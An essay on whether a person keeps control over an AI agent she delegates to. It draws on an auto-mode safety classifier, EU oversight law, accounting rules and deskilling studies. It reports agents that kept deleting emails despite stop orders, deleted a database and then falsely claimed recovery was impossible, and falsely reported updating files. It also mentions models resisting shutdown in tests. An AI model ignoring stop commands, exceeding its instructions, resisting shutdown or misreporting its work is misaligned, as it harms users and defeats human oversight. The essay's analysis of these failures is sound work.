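In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. In this mode the agent takes most actions without asking the user. A separate AI classifier checks its actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

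The company mainly argues that the classifier is safer than people's actual behavior. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In 800 cases it blocked a command that the tester had approved, while the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed in only six. Many users had also given up on approving actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

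Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more proposed code changes.

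In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far, the classifier let 17% through. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work might not cover permanently overwriting its history. Anthropic accepted that auto mode could be a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

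The classifier may have one advantage over a human supervisor. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to approve a bad action. If Ruth has to approve the purchase of a fund, she may have to rely mostly on the agent's explanation.

Ruth could still own her agent's power by Pettit's standard if something else exercised the veto for her and reliably followed her wishes. Claude Code's users keep formal authority over auto mode because they can add rules to it or switch it off. But the same company supplies both the agent and the check on it. If Ruth's provider earned a commission on certain funds, it might not build a classifier that blocked their purchase. A check from a company that had nothing to gain from the sale would protect her better.

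### The inbox that an agent wouldn't stop deleting

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction to wait, and it began deleting her emails.

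Willison (2026) describes the screenshots Yue posted of what followed. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands to delete more. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that she later told the agent it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

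Accounts of the damage differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that hundreds were deleted.

Within a minute or so, Yue had noticed the problem, judged it correctly and given her first order to stop. Her override failed only at the last step, because the commands she sent through the agent's own chat had no effect. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on how the agent handled a message.

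OpenClaw's developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list of phrases that halt the agent, according to its release notes (OpenClaw, 2026). The phrase must still be the whole message, so a user who panics and types a longer sentence may not stop the agent. A plain button would be easier to use in an emergency.

Ruth's agent runs on her provider's servers, so she can't stop it by going to the machine and shutting it down. She needs a stop control that acts on the program directly, or one the provider doesn't control, such as her bank's option to freeze a card. If she can only ask the agent to stop, she depends on its cooperation, as she did with the loyal delegate who held her only passwords. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, and researchers have studied the problem mathematically in the "off-switch game".

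### Which actions people want to approve

People stop reading an agent's requests when they get too many, so it matters which actions the agent asks about. The 20 students in *Assistant or Actor?* cared more about an email than about decisions with higher stakes.

Students in the study rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted OpenClaw to ask first on each of five tasks. The average was 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor, but only 2.40 for checking that they were about to submit the right version of an assignment, which the researchers had classed as the highest-stakes task. The students could look at the chosen file before acting on it, but they couldn't take back the email after it was sent.

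All 20 participants said the riskiest part of the email task was the agent sending the message without asking for confirmation, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret". A person can feel it even when the delegate has done the job well, because it took a step she wanted to authorise herself. One student felt this way despite having told the agent to send the email once it was written.

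The participants were all computer science students, though. Unlike the other tasks, the email was irreversible, another person would see it, and that person was a professor, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered most. A sensible rule for Ruth's agent might still be to ask before it sends letters or signs contracts but not before it compares savings rates.

That rule would help only with actions the agent recognises as needing approval. In the survey part of *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users each rated five of 23 kinds of agent failure for seriousness and how easy they would be to notice. The kinds they considered most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice (rank correlation −0.61), including getting around security controls and taking consequential actions without asking.

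People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience may teach people what to look for. But people can only report failures they noticed, so the survey may make failures look easier to notice than they are.

The researchers recommend that agents preview the whole task beforehand, organise progress updates around the user's goals, and provide evidence such as screenshots afterwards. The evidence should not come only from the agent's account. One Reddit user in their collection found that an agent had reported updating fifteen files when it had not updated any.

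Supervision on this scale takes time. Goldman repeats an investor's account of a friend who left a party early to get back to his agents. If Ruth had to watch her agent all evening, it would save her little of the trouble she wanted to avoid.

### A small power to adjust

People value even a limited override. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' scores on a standardised test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which the researchers told them was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

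In a second experiment, the researchers varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust forecasts by up to two points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. People seemed to want some control but not to care much about the amount.

In these experiments, participants who could adjust the model slightly were more likely to use it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result. But the same preference for a model they can adjust could lead people to delegate too much. If Ruth feels in charge because she can change the wording of the agent's letters, she might hand over her savings as well, although she has no practical way to stop a bad trade. Her willingness to delegate is therefore poor evidence that her override gives her much control.

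### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires more than a nominal override for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. To judge when to intervene, they must also be able to understand the system's limits, detect when it is behaving unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly, and they must stay aware that people tend to rely too much on machines. For some systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the law generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed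 it.

These measures must be proportionate to the risks and to the system's autonomy, which leaves room to argue about what is enough. A company could give an employee a stop button and some training, then ask her to review a thousand decisions a day. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, she would approve most of them without looking. The company could point to every feature on the list, but it would be hard to call her review effective oversight.

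None of this binds providers yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself* gives the new dates as December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and machinery. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the delayed duties.

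Even then, Article 14 would probably do little for someone in Ruth's position. She lives in Britain, and an agent that runs a person's own errands doesn't clearly count as high-risk. If she lived in France and a bank used AI to assess her loan application, the system would be covered, but only the bank's staff could override it. The bank would be the delegator, so Article 14 would help it keep control of its system without giving Ruth any power over the decision.

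## When the cost of taking power back is acceptable

All three of Ruth's powers take time or money to use, such as an evening checking a fund, a weekend moving her accounts or a cancellation fee. A delegate can serve her badly without consequence until stopping it is worth that time or money.

### How far service can fall

Suppose faithful service from Ruth's agent would be worth £1,000 to her over the next year. The best alternative would be worth £900, but switching would cost her £300 in fees, time and trouble, leaving her with £600. She would be better off leaving only if her current agent's service were worth less than that. The agent therefore has £400 of unchecked discretion, because the service could get that much worse without giving her a reason to leave.

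Call the value of faithful service *F*, the value of the best alternative *A* and the cost of leaving *C*. Ruth leaves when her service is worth less than *A* − *C*, so the discretion is

*F* − (*A* − *C*) = (*F* − *A*) + *C*.

In this case, £300 of the discretion comes from the cost of leaving and £100 comes from nobody else being quite as good. A law that made leaving free would remove only the £300.

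| Situation | Faithful service | Best alternative | Cost of leaving | Ruth leaves below | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | £1,000 | £900 | £300 | £600 | £400 |
| Easier exit | £1,000 | £900 | £50 | £850 | £150 |
| Equal rival, free exit | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| Much better agent | £1,500 | £900 | £300 | £600 | £900 |
| No rival, only her own paperwork | £1,000 | £400 | £50 | £350 | £650 |
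| Very costly exit | £1,000 | £900 | £1,200 | −£300 | £1,300 |

In the last row, Ruth would accept an agent that did her up to £300 more harm than good. The much better agent could do more for her, but she can still count on only £600, as in the starting case. That is 40% of what faithful service would be worth, down from 60%.

That percentage is one rough measure of how far the capacity is hers. It rises smoothly as leaving gets easier, with no obvious point where ownership begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes domination as a matter of degree that doesn't require total power over anyone.

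Ruth pays the cost of leaving only once, so it matters less the longer she expects to need an agent. Spread over three years, £300 comes to £100 a year, and she should leave if the service she receives is worth less than £800 a year. If she plans to retire next spring, she has little time to recover the cost, so the provider can neglect her more before leaving becomes worthwhile.

Override limits smaller losses. If blocking an action takes £5 worth of Ruth's attention, she has no reason to block one that loses her less than £5. It would take about eighty losses of just under £5 in a year to reduce the value of the agent's service to £600.

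All this assumes that Ruth knows the figures. If she thinks her service is worth £100 more than it is, its real value can fall to £500 before she leaves. She might also overestimate the cost of stepping in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, against repeated instructions. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, so anyone who believed it would have had no reason to try.

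Past mistakes can also change the value of leaving an agent in charge. Yan and colleagues analysed 163 coding sessions and 950 runs of other tasks, and found that knowing about an agent's earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. They call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional. But if errors do cluster, Ruth can expect worse service than the yearly average just after a serious mistake, so she should be readier to take over than that average suggests.

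### Who uses the discretion

In the standard economic account of delegation, a delegate uses discretion to serve his own interests, perhaps by working less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interests of its own but can still make decisions the delegator would not have made. Because instructions are never complete, an agent told to resolve customer complaints quickly may close them unresolved. An agent may also act on information the delegator would have rejected, such as a seller's own web page.

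The provider does have interests. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) separates a client's delegation to a wealth manager from the manager's delegation to an AI system, and models the AI as simply carrying out the specification it receives. Ruth's arrangement has the same structure. Her provider could use the £400 to raise its price or steer her towards funds that pay it commission. Bad instructions could also waste the money without benefiting anyone.

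The £400 is an upper limit, and a conscientious provider might never use any of it. For Carter and Kramer, it matters how likely the provider is to use it. For Pettit, Ruth depends on the provider's goodwill for that £400 however likely that is.

Ruth could try to negotiate better service instead of leaving, but the £600 would also limit what she could get. In Zhang and Xu's model of users, agent companies and platforms, each party's bargaining position depends on what it would get without an agreement. A provider that knows her figures has little reason to offer her much more than £600.

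### Workers who are costly to replace

Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, used a similar calculation to explain why some employees get to decide how they do their jobs. In their model, a manager needs a worker for a two-stage project. The manager can learn which approach is best and order the worker to follow it, but he can't do the work himself. If the worker disobeys, the manager's only recourse is to replace the worker before the second stage.

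The threat to replace a worker works only if the manager would carry it out. Suppose doing the second stage the right way is worth £1,000 to him, and a new worker has a 70% chance of preferring that way. Replacing a worker who is sure to do it the wrong way is then worth £700 to the manager on average, so if finding and training someone new costs £800, he will keep the disobedient worker.

The worker must also mind losing the job. Suppose doing things his own way is worth £200 to him at each stage, and he values anything in the second stage at 80% of its value now. If he obeys, he gives up £200 now and gets £200 later, which he values at £160 now. If he disobeys, he gets £200 now but has to find another job later. He obeys only if finding one would cost him more than £50.

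If either condition fails, the manager may do best to leave the decision to the worker, even when he knows more about it than the worker. Marino and colleagues give the example of a university dean, who may have firm views about teaching but can hardly dismiss a tenured professor for ignoring them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, by contrast, a subordinate gains real authority by being better informed.

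They tested the idea on corporations with at least 20 employees in two US surveys of organisations, from 1996–97 and 2002. Managers and personnel officers rated how much choice workers had over the best way to do their jobs, from 1 (none) to 5 (complete).

| What the firm reported | Change in workers' choice, 1996–97 | Change in workers' choice, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers harder to replace (per step on the survey's measure) | +0.11 | +0.21 |
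| Training that other employers would value | +0.37 | Not recorded separately |
| Training useful only to the firm | +0.18, not clearly different from zero | Not recorded separately |
| Any training | Not used | +0.22, not clearly different from zero |

Both estimates for harder-to-replace workers are statistically significant, and they grew when the researchers controlled for other differences between firms. Training that other employers value should make it easier for workers to leave, so the result on training also fits the model.

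We can't conclude from the surveys that workers had autonomy because they were costly to replace. Workers who are hard to replace often know more than their managers, which is also a good reason to let them decide. Controlling for wages in the 2002 data deals with part of this problem, since skilled workers usually earn more. The results reasonably support the idea that separation costs shift control towards the delegate, but we can't tell from them how large the shift is.

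In the model, Ruth's threat to leave works only if the provider believes she would be better off leaving and minds losing her subscription. Marino and colleagues show that a threat can also fail when a manager has too many people to replace at once, because each further dismissal disrupts the work more. If Ruth used separate agents for her savings, letters and contracts, she could probably replace one in a weekend. If all three got worse together, she might have to put up with two of them for a while.

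### An accounting rule for delegated power

Accountants have to decide whose power a delegate is using, because a company must include any business it controls in its group accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets the rules that companies in many countries follow. Under *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), known as IFRS 10, an investor controls another entity, such as a fund, if the investor has power over the entity, stands to gain or lose from its performance, and can use that power to affect those gains or losses.

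Power here means existing rights that give the investor the "current ability to direct" the activities that most affect the entity's returns. The investor doesn't need to have used these rights. In the IASB's reasons for the standard (republished by New Zealand's External Reporting Board), an investor with 70% of the votes has power even if it has never voted and the holder of the other 30% always does. This is close to virtual control, although the standard doesn't require the investor to pay attention.

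If an investor delegates decisions to an agent, the standard treats the decision rights as the investor's own. The guidance in the Australian Accounting Standards Board's (AASB) version of the standard defines an agent as someone engaged primarily to act on behalf and for the benefit of others. A fund manager who works mainly for himself is a principal, and may have to include the whole fund in his own accounts.

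Only substantive rights count, not those that exist only on paper. The guidance lists seven kinds of barrier that may prevent a right from being substantive, and Ruth could face any of them.

| Barrier in the guidance | A version Ruth might meet |
|---|---|
| Penalties or incentives that prevent or deter use | A £200 fee for cancelling early |
| An exercise price that prevents or deters use | A charge for buying back her own records that exceeds their value |
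| Terms that make use unlikely, such as narrow timing | Cancellation only in the first week of January |
| No explicit, reasonable way to use the right | A contract that allows cancellation but doesn't explain how to do it |
| No access to the necessary information | Monthly reports that leave out losses |
| Operational obstacles, such as a lack of other managers who could do the work | No other agent that can search sixty banks |
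| Laws or regulations that prevent use | A court order freezing her accounts |

The accountant also considers whether the holder would gain anything by using the right. An option to buy shares for far more than their market price, for example, probably isn't substantive.

### Delays and emergency powers

A right must also be usable when decisions need to be made. In four of the guidance's examples, shareholders can change a company's main policies only at a meeting. The next scheduled meeting is eight months away, but they can call a special meeting with 30 days' notice.

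An investor who holds most of the votes has power, even if she must wait 30 days to use it. So does an investor with a binding contract to buy a majority of the shares in 25 days, because no one else can change the policies before she takes over. An option to buy the majority in 25 days also gives an investor power if using it would clearly be profitable. But an investor whose contract completes in six months doesn't have power yet, because the present shareholders could call a meeting and change the policies first.

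A delay is harmless if nobody can decide anything important in the meantime. Ruth's agent moves money every night, so 30 days' notice could expose her to 30 nights of bad decisions. The IASB accepts that removing an agent takes time, and asks whether the steps are significant enough to take away the investor's current ability to direct things. A month's notice might be fine for an agent that renews her van insurance once a year but too long for one that trades her savings.

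Some rights, which the guidance calls protective rights, protect their holder without giving her power. For example, a bank that can seize a borrower's assets after a missed payment doesn't run the borrower's business. Protective rights apply in exceptional circumstances or to fundamental changes, and an investor who holds only protective rights can't have power or stop someone else from having it. If Ruth could block only transactions above £20,000, her override would probably be protective. If the agent needed her approval for its ordinary decisions, it would generally count as her agent under the guidance.

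However, a right that depends on some event can give its holder power over a business, not just protection. In one example, a business does nothing but collect debts. There is nothing to decide while people pay on time, so whoever manages unpaid debts has power over the business, even if everyone has paid so far. Rights can also change in importance. If a borrower breaks the terms of a loan and the lender's emergency rights come into force, accountants must reassess who controls the borrower.

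### Removing a manager without cause

If a single party has a substantive right to remove a decision maker without giving a reason, the decision maker is an agent under the guidance, regardless of other factors. The IASB considers no other single factor conclusive. This rule is the closest the standard comes to the idea that a person owns the power she can take back, and it relies on revocation alone.

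Three of the guidance's examples show how much the terms of removal matter. A fund manager has wide discretion and earns 1% of the fund's assets each year plus 20% of its profits above a set level.

| The manager's own stake in the fund | How investors can remove the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | By majority vote, but only for breach of contract | Agent |
| 20% | By majority vote, but only for breach of contract | May be a principal who controls the fund |
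| 20% | An independent board reappoints the manager each year, and other managers could do the work | Agent |

A right to remove the manager only for breach is merely protective, because investors cannot use it against a manager who keeps to the contract but makes decisions they dislike. In the first case, the manager is an agent because his stake is small. The second and third cases differ only in how the investors can remove him, and that difference can determine whether the power belongs to him or to them.

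A manager holds 35% of the shares in an investment vehicle, and those shares take the first losses. The other investors can remove him at any time by majority vote, without giving a reason. But they are numerous and unconnected, so under the guidance their right carries little weight and the manager is considered to control the vehicle. The more people who must agree to use a right, the less likely it is to be substantive.

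By the same reasoning, someone with a minority of the votes can have control. In one example, a shareholder with 48% controls a company because thousands of others hold no more than 1% each and have no arrangement to act together. In another, a shareholder with 45% lacks control because two others with 26% each could together outvote him.

An independent board can help scattered investors act together, although the IASB sees it as a way for them to exercise their rights and doesn't generally count it as a single party. Ruth can cancel her subscription without anyone's help. But if she and 200,000 other customers could change the provider's commission policy only by voting together, their right would be of little use unless someone organised the vote.

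The guidance gives much less weight to exit. In another example, investors can take their money out of a fund, within limits, but have no substantive rights over the manager's decisions. An investor who withdraws takes back her own share and leaves the manager in charge of the rest. For Ruth's own savings, exit and revocation have nearly the same effect, because moving all her money to another agent also ends the first agent's authority over it.

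### Where the accounting test stops helping

Suppose we treat Ruth's savings as a fund and her provider as its manager. She gets all the gains and losses, pays a flat fee at the market rate and can dismiss the provider without giving a reason. If she faces none of the listed barriers, the provider is her agent and its decision rights count as hers.

If the agent holds the only passwords to six of Ruth's accounts, though, her right to dismiss the provider probably isn't substantive for those six, and an accountant would have to weigh the other factors. The provider charges a flat fee and has no stake in her savings, so it would still look like an agent, and the standard could credit Ruth with power over accounts she can't get into. That might be sensible in financial statements, which should show who gains and loses. As a test of whose power it is, it would make the same mistake as crediting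 a child with a generous trustee's power.

The IASB points out that control, as it uses the term, is not the same as power, because a controller must also have returns at stake. The standard also allows at most one controller, while ownership of a capacity seems to come in degrees. Unless other rights are involved, the standard doesn't count economic dependence as power, even when a supplier depends on its main customer. But Ruth's dependence on her provider is what gives the provider £400 of discretion.

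An earlier interpretation treated designing an entity to run on "autopilot" as evidence of control, but the IASB decided that helping to design an entity isn't enough by itself to control it. This counts somewhat against the view that Ruth owns what her agent does merely because she wrote its instructions.

The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 10, IFRS 11 and IFRS 12* (2022) concluded that the standard was working as intended, although some people consulted said that applying it could take significant judgement. The IASB's *Responding to the feedback* records that, during the review, IASB staff recommended referring the relationship between substantive and protective rights to the committee that interprets the standards. So accountants can use the distinction, but they still disagree about some cases.

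### Three standards for an acceptable cost

Under one standard, the cost of taking power back is acceptable if the delegator has a reasonable alternative. Under a second, it depends on how the cost compares with what is at stake. Under a third, the cost must not deter her from taking power back when she needs to, which is close to the accountants' test for a substantive right. The cases below assume that Ruth will need an agent for one more year.

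| Ruth's situation | Reasonable alternative | Proportionate cost | No deterrence when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her agent manages £80,000 and overcharges her by £200. Leaving for an equal rival costs £300. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Her agent is about to lose £30,000. Leaving for an equal rival costs £2,000 up front, and she can raise only £400. | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| Leaving costs £5, but nobody else can do the work. | No | Yes | No, if she needs the work done |
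| Her agent's service is worth £20. Leaving for an equal rival costs £15. | Yes | No | Yes, for any loss above £15 |

Proportionality can be too lenient. A fee of £2,000 is small next to a loss of £30,000, but that doesn't help someone who can't raise the money. It can also be too strict, since £15 is a large share of £20 but would hardly stop Ruth from dealing with a problem she cared about. The reasonable-alternative standard covers the case where nobody can replace the delegate, but not the case where a delegate steadily overcharges Ruth and she could replace it for £300.

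US mutual fund law shows how proportionality can help when exit is impractical. A fund can usually end its adviser's contract at short notice, but Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court to Address Investment Adviser Fees* (2009) explains that it can't practically do so because the adviser typically set the fund up and provides almost all its management. Courts can instead review the adviser's fee. The Seventh Circuit's *Jerry Jones v. Harris Associates* (2015) repeats the Supreme Court's test, under which an adviser is liable only if its fee is "so disproportionately large that it bears no reasonable relationship to the services rendered" and couldn't have resulted from independent bargaining.

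This test limits how much an adviser can take from a fund that can't leave, but it doesn't give the fund any more say over how the adviser invests. Price controls on AI agents would have the same weakness. If a regulator capped the price of Ruth's subscription, her provider couldn't turn all of its £400 into higher prices, but it could still let the service get worse.

The deterrence standard seems to fit ownership best of the three, because a preference can't be decisive if its holder would never act on it. But every cost deters some use, so someone has to decide which uses matter. It would be unreasonable to require that leaving over a £2 mistake be worth the cost to Ruth. A workable version might start from the losses she most needs to prevent, such as losing her savings, and require that she could afford to act before each of them happened.

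The standard also has to specify whose reluctance counts. Ruth dislikes paperwork so much that a two-page form might keep her with a bad agent for months. The form takes away much of her control if only her own reactions matter, but if a typical customer's reactions are the test, the form is fine and the problem is hers. A typical customer is probably the better guide for a regulator who can't write separate rules for everyone. But a provider that knows Ruth hates forms and makes hers longer for that reason shouldn't be able to defend itself by pointing out that most people would have filled it in.

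Meeting any of these standards may still not be enough. *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination* argues that capitalists dominate workers even when workers can easily leave a particular firm, and even when a basic income would let them stop working altogether. Something similar could be true of AI providers as a group. If they all steer customers' savings into the same commission-paying products, free exit removes *C* from the formula but leaves the gap between faithful service and the best service any of them offers.

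### Costs that fall on other people

So far, only Ruth has borne the cost of leaving. Suppose her agent also pays her elderly mother's bills, and switching would cause her mother £200 worth of trouble. If Ruth ignored this, she would still leave when her service fell below £600. If she counted half of that £200, leaving would cost her £400 in all, and she would stay until her service fell below £500, so caring about her mother would give the provider another £100 of discretion.

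Marino and colleagues found the same effect when they modeled managers who hate to dismiss anyone. Such a manager delegates more, and may seem to have unusually obedient workers, because he avoids giving orders they would disobey.

A provider could exploit this by encouraging customers to link their relatives' accounts. Each link might be useful, but it would also give the customer another reason to put up with bad service. Under the deterrence standard, harm to others counts to the extent that it would keep the delegator from leaving, so a selfish customer would meet the standard more easily than a considerate one.

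Proportionality can include everyone's losses, whether or not the delegator cares about them, so it is better for deciding whether Ruth ought to leave or whether a law should let her leave immediately. If her mother would miss a week of medicine deliveries, Ruth should probably give enough notice for someone to arrange a replacement, even if she has the right to cancel today. The agent's power would still be fully hers during the notice period, as long as she could stop the agent from touching her own savings.

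## How a revocable delegation becomes irrevocable in practice

Ruth's contract lets her cancel her agent today and will still let her do so in ten years. By then, she may have forgotten how to do the paperwork, and the people who could have helped her may have retired. She could lose the ability to withdraw in practice even if the contract never changes.

### Forgetting how to do the work

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill comes from four Polish clinics where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date.

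Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the doctors' unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced (795) with those from the three months after (648) (Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies in their careers. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and a fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

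Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which can affect how much they find. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani noted that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

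In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors moved their attention to other parts of the job. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors' skill at working without AI lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study only to generate hypotheses.

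A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three.

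Doctors in the Polish study were still using the software on other patients when they worked without it, whereas those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, a doctor who gives up the software for good might soon recover, but one whose software fails for an afternoon might do worse than she once did without it.

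Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials comparing their work with and without AI may exaggerate how much the AI adds. Ruth could likewise overestimate her agent by comparing its letters with the ones she writes today, after a year without practice.

### Skills people never acquire

Research on programming mostly measures whether people learn a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that, among 52 developers, those with AI weren't significantly faster at the task and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. Those who handed the work to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to use it that way and may have been weaker learners to begin with.

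In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students without AI spent an average of 11.4 minutes on one task, and students with it spent 5.9. Researchers then asked them to recall a line of their own code. In a quiz immediately afterwards, 24% of the AI group couldn't recall any, and in a second quiz 41% couldn't. In the group without AI, the figure was 4% both times.

In other experiments, AI assistance did not always reduce unaided performance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised students' unaided test scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial of about a thousand school pupils, Bastani and colleagues found that a standard AI tutor lowered unaided exam scores by 17%, but a version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable harm.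 Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across whole populations.

People can also lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. Ruth needs to be able to tell when her agent has written a bad insurance letter, and to have some other way of getting letters written. She doesn't need to be able to write a good one herself. However, engineers' accounts in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) suggest that the ability to check work may fade along with the ability to do it, since they report reading less of other people's code as well as learning fewer programming languages.

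### Nobody left to take over

Ruth could do without the skill if a local bookkeeper had it, but the bookkeeper needs enough clients to stay in business. If most of those clients switch to agents, the bookkeeper will retire or find other work, and Ruth will lose her fallback because of other people's decisions.

Something similar may be starting in software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms had grown by 6% to 12%. These figures don't show how much of the fall AI caused, and firms still have plenty of experienced developers to rely on. The shortage would come when those developers retired, because AI most easily does the routine jobs on which beginners used to learn.

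A fallback can disappear before AI is good enough to replace it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to take it over. If that forecast is wrong, the people who would have learned the skill will have trained for something else. Fan points out that societies have recovered from earlier technological change by teaching each new generation what the economy had come to need. This remedy depends on people continuing to learn.

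Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule routine work or simulations with the AI switched off, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. A hospital that recorded only the combined figure could lose the ability to work without the AI and not notice.

### What only the agent knows

An agent can also become hard to replace because of what it has learned. Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks partly by how much history and awareness of the surroundings they require. Their concern is privacy, and they note that tasks needing little context are easier to give to less trusted delegates. But a task that needs a lot of context is also harder to move to another agent.

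Suppose that in its second year Ruth's agent accepts a higher excess on her insurance in return for cover on pianos in transit, and arranges her loan payments around the months when schools pay her. Neither arrangement is secret, but a successor who saw only the policy and the payment dates might try to improve both and leave the pianos uninsured in transit. Import tools can move the facts an agent has stored, but not the insurer's habit of settling queries with that agent.

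The evidence for this route is indirect, because the surveys of American firms linked autonomy to difficulty of replacement in human workers, not software. Ruth could protect herself by having her agent record its reasons clearly enough for a stranger to follow, and by asking a stranger to check whether they can follow them.

### No longer wanting to leave

Ruth could keep every ability she needs but no longer want to use them. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, from one week in December 2025, for ones that might distort a person's beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values.

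Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. There were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief in 0.048%, and signs of an action at odds with the user's values in 0.018%. At least a moderate risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

The findings on reliance are the most relevant to withdrawal. In one group of severe cases, people asked Claude what to do before almost every action, worried about running out of messages, and kept returning "despite stated intentions to act independently", although they could have closed the app at any time. In roughly a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed.

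The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower than average where the user had acted against her own values, often because she said she regretted it. A user who has come to believe what the AI told her lacks the reason to stop using it that she would have if she regretted a message it wrote for her.

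This could get worse if companies trained their models to earn good ratings. Anthropic uses models to score answers during training, and Sharma and colleagues tested one of them on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common such replies were.

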